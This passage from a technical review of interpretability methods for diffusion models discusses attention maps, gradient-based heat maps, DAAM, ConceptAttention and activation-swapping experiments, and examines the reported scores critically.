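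FID fell in every case, by 3 to 27 percent. For DDPM on faces, changing only the noise gave an FID of 8.514, changing only the attention gave 8.450, and changing both gave 8.369. The method appears to improve FID, but probably not by pointing the model to its flaws. An average over many pictures cannot locate a flaw in a single picture, such as a distorted ear. It can show where flaws are common on faces, because faces sit in roughly the same place in every picture. Flowers vary much more in position and shape, so an average should help less with them, but they showed the largest improvement.

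Lee and colleagues describe the change to the noise as stronger noise in the flawed regions, but adding a fixed map shifts the average of the noise and leaves its spread unchanged. The shift is also very small. In the combined version for faces, λ was 0.01, so if M runs from 0 to 1, the shift is at most a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Retraining with a plain bright spot in the centre instead of M would show whether the positions of the flaws matter.

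### Synthetic MRI scans

In medicine, people may want to know which real scans a synthetic one resembles. Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and examined its output with prototype networks instead of Grad-CAM. These networks store typical patches from the training images, called prototypes, compare them with patches of a synthetic scan, and list the prototypes it most resembles.

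They also mapped the size of the predicted noise at each step. It was high everywhere at first and later dropped along tissue boundaries, which they interpret as the model focusing on anatomy. These maps use no target score or gradient, so they show what the noise predictor output but not why. The model also received an outline of the breast as input, so it did not have to produce all of the structure from noise.

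Dey and Saikia compared three prototype networks by a faithfulness score,

F = (1/m) Σ_j q_j · corr(prototype j, image),

where m is the number of prototypes and q_j is the relative influence of prototype j. The best network, EPPNet, scored 0.1534, followed by ProtoPool with 0.1420 and PPNet with 0.0965. They give the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the influences q_j add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, so F can never be higher than 1/m. A score of 0.1534 is possible only with six prototypes or fewer. If the networks had different numbers of prototypes, their scores are not comparable.

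The score also measures resemblance and does not depend on the diffusion model, so a real scan could get the same score as a synthetic one. Testing whether certain training images influenced a feature of the synthetic scans would require removing those images, retraining the diffusion model and checking whether the feature becomes rarer.

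## Heat maps for single words in text-to-image models, 2021 to 2026

DF-CAM cannot make separate heat maps for words such as "horse" and "astronaut". Many researchers therefore use attention weights instead of gradients. A text-to-image model calculates how much weight to give each word of the prompt at every position in the picture. These weights form one grid per word, and reading them doesn't require a target score or a backward pass.

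### Cross-attention

The layers that link words to positions are called cross-attention layers. Using learned weights, such a layer turns the feature values at each position into a list of numbers called a query, and each word into two lists, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key:

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d).

The rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K are the keys, and d is the length of each list. The softmax runs over the words, so the weights at each position add up to 1. As *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) explains, column n of A is the attention map of word n. The layer's output at position p is a mixture of the words' values:

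output(p) = Σ_n A(p, n) · value(n).

Suppose the prompt has two words and the picture two positions, one on a dog and one on a rug.

| | Q Kᵀ / √d for "dog" | Q Kᵀ / √d for "rug" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "rug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the dog | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Position on the rug | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The attention map for "dog" is the column with 0.88 and 0.27. The weights at each position must add up to 1 across the words, so the 0.27 on the rug does not prove that "dog" affected the rug. A real model has many such layers, each with several heads that do the same calculation in parallel with different learned weights.

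### Weighting attention by its gradient

The transformer method closest to Grad-CAM combines attention weights with gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object that attention weights come from queries and keys alone and leave out the values. In the example, let the value of "dog" be the single number 0.1 and the value of "rug" be 5. At the position on the dog, "dog" has by far the larger weight, but it adds only 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088 to the output, while "rug" adds 0.12 × 5 = 0.60.

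Their rule multiplies each weight by the derivative of the target score y with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of ReLU( ∂y/∂A · A ).

The derivative brings the values back in. If g is the derivative of y with respect to the layer's output at position p, then

∂y/∂A(p, n) = g · value(n),

so the product of weight and derivative is the word's contribution to a linear approximation of the score. With g = 1, the products are the 0.088 and 0.60 from the example.

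Since attention weights are never negative, this rule is LayerCAM's formula with heads in place of feature maps, apart from a constant factor. Like LayerCAM, it can give a positive score even when the negative evidence outweighs the positive. For example, if one head has a weight of 0.9 and a derivative of −1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a derivative of 2, the products are −0.9 and 0.6. Their total is negative, but the rule replaces −0.9 with zero and averages over the two heads, which gives 0.3.

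To combine the layers, Chefer and colleagues start from a table in which each token (a piece of text or a patch of the image) depends only on itself. For attention within a single set of tokens, each layer then updates the table R:

R ← R + Ā · R.

They ran a deletion test on an image classifier built from attention layers and measured the classifier's accuracy instead of the class probability (lower is better). The rule scored 17.32, the last layer's raw attention weights 23.99, and Grad-CAM applied to the same layer's heads 34.06. Grad-CAM did worse than the raw attention weights, which use no gradients, so using a gradient does not guarantee a more faithful map.

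Chefer and colleagues could differentiate the score of a class or an answer in every network they used. A text-to-image model has no such score, so someone would first have to choose what to differentiate.

### Adding up the attention maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, rejected gradients as impractical because they would need a backward pass for every pixel at every step, or nearly 8 million passes for a 512 by 512 pixel image generated in 30 steps. That is true if each pixel is explained separately, but a single target for a whole region needs only one backward pass per step.

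Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every attention map for a word to the size of the picture and adds them all up:

D_n(x, y) = Σ over layers, heads and steps of the enlarged A(x, y, n).

They turned this sum into an outline by keeping the pixels with values above a fixed share of the maximum, usually 40 percent. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 100 captions, outlined the objects by hand and measured how much the maps overlapped with the hand-drawn outlines.

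| Method | Overlap, 80 common categories | Overlap, all countable nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8% | 53.6% |
| DAAM | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| CLIPSeg, trained with outlines | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Mask R-CNN, trained with outlines | 82.9% | 32.1% |

Mask R-CNN can recognize only the 80 categories, which explains its drop in the last column. DAAM is also given the word to locate, while STEGO is not, so their comparison is uneven. When Tang and colleagues swapped nouns between captions to produce improbable scenes, DAAM still reached 60.8 and 58.3 percent.

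Fifty online workers also rated how well the maps reflected words of different kinds. On average, they rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good", and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". These averages exclude any word that at least one of its three raters found too abstract to judge. The ratings, like the outlines, test localisation, and Tang and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration of plausibility.

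DAAM treats all heads equally, which is questionable because heads respond to different things. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores called head relevance vectors to identify the heads most responsive to a given visual concept. Adding up the maps from all steps also hides how they change over time. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept the steps separate for 60 prompts with 16 random starts each. In their example of a bird on a branch, the maps moved most in the early steps and settled later.

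The maps can help diagnose failures. For prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the two animals. In Tang and colleagues' test of 1,000 two-object prompts, both objects appeared in 71.7 to 77.5 percent of pictures where the two words' maps overlapped little, but in 9.8 to 36 percent where they overlapped heavily. The overlap may not be the cause of the missing object. It may be a result, because if the picture contains only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may highlight the giraffe.

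### Attention between two pictures

Some diffusion models take a reference picture instead of a prompt, for instance to show a person wearing a particular shirt. *I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) makes two maps for such models. One shows which parts of the generated picture are tied to the reference, and the other shows which parts of the reference are tied to the generated picture. In the shirt example, the maps let a reader check whether the model used the logo.

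The model applies the softmax over the patches of the reference, so the weights at each generated position add up to 1. The map on the reference uses these weights. Averaging them over the reference would give every generated position the same value, so the map on the generated picture needs another calculation. Park and Jang swap the model's queries and keys and apply the softmax over the generated positions. The model never used the resulting weights to produce the picture.

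### Diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-shaped network with a transformer, which processes image patches and words together and updates both at every layer. Their attention layers still link patches to words, but only to words in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this by adding extra tokens for concepts such as "dog" or "sky". These tokens pass through the layers with the same learned weights as the prompt's words. They draw on the image patches and on one another, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same. The heat map compares the attention layer's outputs for patches and concepts:

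map = softmax( o_patch · o_concept ),

where the softmax runs over the concepts. The outputs o are mixtures of values, so this comparison uses information that the attention weights leave out.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on two collections of photographs with marked outlines.

| Method and network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PASCAL VOC, one category per picture | PASCAL VOC, several categories |
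|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.04% | 76.45% | 51.39% |
| Attention weights, Flux | 59.90% | 54.77% | 27.04% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56% | 55.95% | 10.97% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62% | 45.01% | not reported |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 40.82% | 44.90% | not reported |

The two Flux rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same network. Grad-CAM ran on CLIP, which does not generate pictures, so its low score is little evidence of how Grad-CAM would do on Flux. The difference between the two DAAM rows also shows that scores depend heavily on the network.

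These were real photographs. Helbling and colleagues added noise to them and passed them through Flux. The maps locate a dog well even though the model did not draw it. Accurate maps are therefore weaker evidence that a word caused an object to be generated, including in DAAM's tests. A model may give the word "dog" a large weight at a position because it recognises a dog there, whether or not the word caused the dog to appear.

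ConceptAttention is designed so that its extra tokens cannot affect the picture. Their maps therefore show how similar the network's internal values are to a concept, not how the concept affected the picture.

### Large weights and small effects

Researchers often describe attention maps as maps of influence. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) applied DAAM to 16,000 prompts that combined 80 subjects with 50 painting styles. On average, the maps for subject and style overlapped less than those for other pairs of words. Rembrandt was the only style that didn't fit this pattern. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that subject and style tend to influence complementary regions. A direct test would have been to change the style, keep the subject, and record which pixels changed.

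A large weight can have a small effect for several reasons. The word's value may be close to zero, as in the example of the dog and the rug. Two words may have similar values, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. Later layers may also cancel what the attention layer added. Xiao and Legrady therefore warn that viewers may mistake such maps for proof of cause and effect.

Interventions show that attention affects the image. Hertz and colleagues found that reusing one prompt's attention maps for a slightly different prompt preserves the layout. Tang and colleagues applied this method to a rusty shovel in a clean shed, replacing "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel, although the attention weights were the same in all three versions, so the maps could not be used to distinguish the pictures. However, the map for "rusty" had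 covered much of the scene, which is consistent with the word affecting more than the shovel. The experiment consists of a few examples and does not measure how closely the area a word's map covers matches the area the word affects.

A newer experiment changes the network's internal values directly. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, first trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the internal values of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through generation. They then generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. Their target score was

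y = ln P("red") − ln P("blue"),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to each answer (averaged over the tokens if an answer has several). They scored 1,375 components, including attention heads, by multiplying the difference in each component's output between the two pictures by an averaged derivative of y. Finally, they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other picture, at every step, and had another AI model judge whether the attribute had changed.

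| Components swapped | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Chosen with a model that looks at the half-finished picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Chosen with the trained language model | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Swapping 32 components, about 2 percent of the total, changed the attribute in most cases. This is good evidence that the gradient scores found components that affect the attribute, but weaker evidence that those components affect nothing else, because a swap that changed the whole picture would also count as a success. Yamamoto and colleagues also tested only one image generator and did not check the AI judge against human judgments.

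The components with consistently high scores were early layers that process each position separately, without attention, so a map of attention weights omits them. The scores also suggest that the prompt's words contribute less through the attention heads in later steps, whereas DAAM counts every step equally. Yamamoto and colleagues did not compare their results with attention maps, and DAAM was tested on an older type of network, so it is unclear how often a bright region in a DAAM map is misleading.

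### Two maps of the same word

An attention map for "dog" shows that the model gave the word a large weight at the bright positions. It often locates the dog and distinguishes "dog" from "cat" without further work, because each word has its own column of weights. It cannot show whether the word made the picture more or less like a dog, because the weights are never negative.

A gradient map can show this for small changes if its target is related to dogs, such as a classifier's "dog" score for the predicted clean picture.

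The two can also disagree for good reasons. Background grass may raise a classifier's "dog" score while the word "dog" has little weight there. The word may also have a large weight on the dog's back in a late step, when the dog is already finished and small changes no longer matter.

Chefer and colleagues' rule could connect the two if someone applied it to the attention column for "dog" with a target like the classifier's "dog" score. Unlike the gradient in DiffuSAGE, the derivative with respect to the attention weights differs between words, because it includes each word's value vector. To test the resulting map, a researcher could set the attention weight of "dog" to zero at the brightest positions, generate the picture again and measure how much the target changes. The researcher could then repeat this at random positions and compare the two changes.

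### Grad-CAM for diffusion models that write text

*Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains text answers, not generated images, despite its name. It studies language models that receive a finished picture and a question. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing an answer word by word. The heat map lies over the picture and shows which regions supported the answer, much as Selvaraju and colleagues' maps did for captions.

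The target is the sum of the final scores of selected words in the answer:

y = Σ_t z(t),

where z(t) is the score of the word at place t. Zuo and colleagues differentiate it with respect to the image patches' values at an intermediate layer, in a step where the model still holds all the patches. In the model they used, LaViDa, this is only the first step. The rest is ordinary Grad-CAM, followed by four operations that smooth the map, dim its background and remove suspected interference, such as highlights from repeated words like "the".

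On captioned photographs, the new method's finished maps overlapped with marked objects by 30.10 percent, compared with 19.93 percent for Grad-CAM. Almost all of the improvement comes from the four operations that clean up the map after the gradient calculation. Without them, the new method scored 20.12 percent. Smoothing alone raised the score to 25.85 percent.

Zuo and colleagues call the explanations faithful, but they measure only localisation. The overlap score also takes the best match among the marked objects, so a map for "dog" that covers the cat instead may score no lower. A test of faithfulness would remove the highlighted patches and check whether the dog is still mentioned in the model's output.
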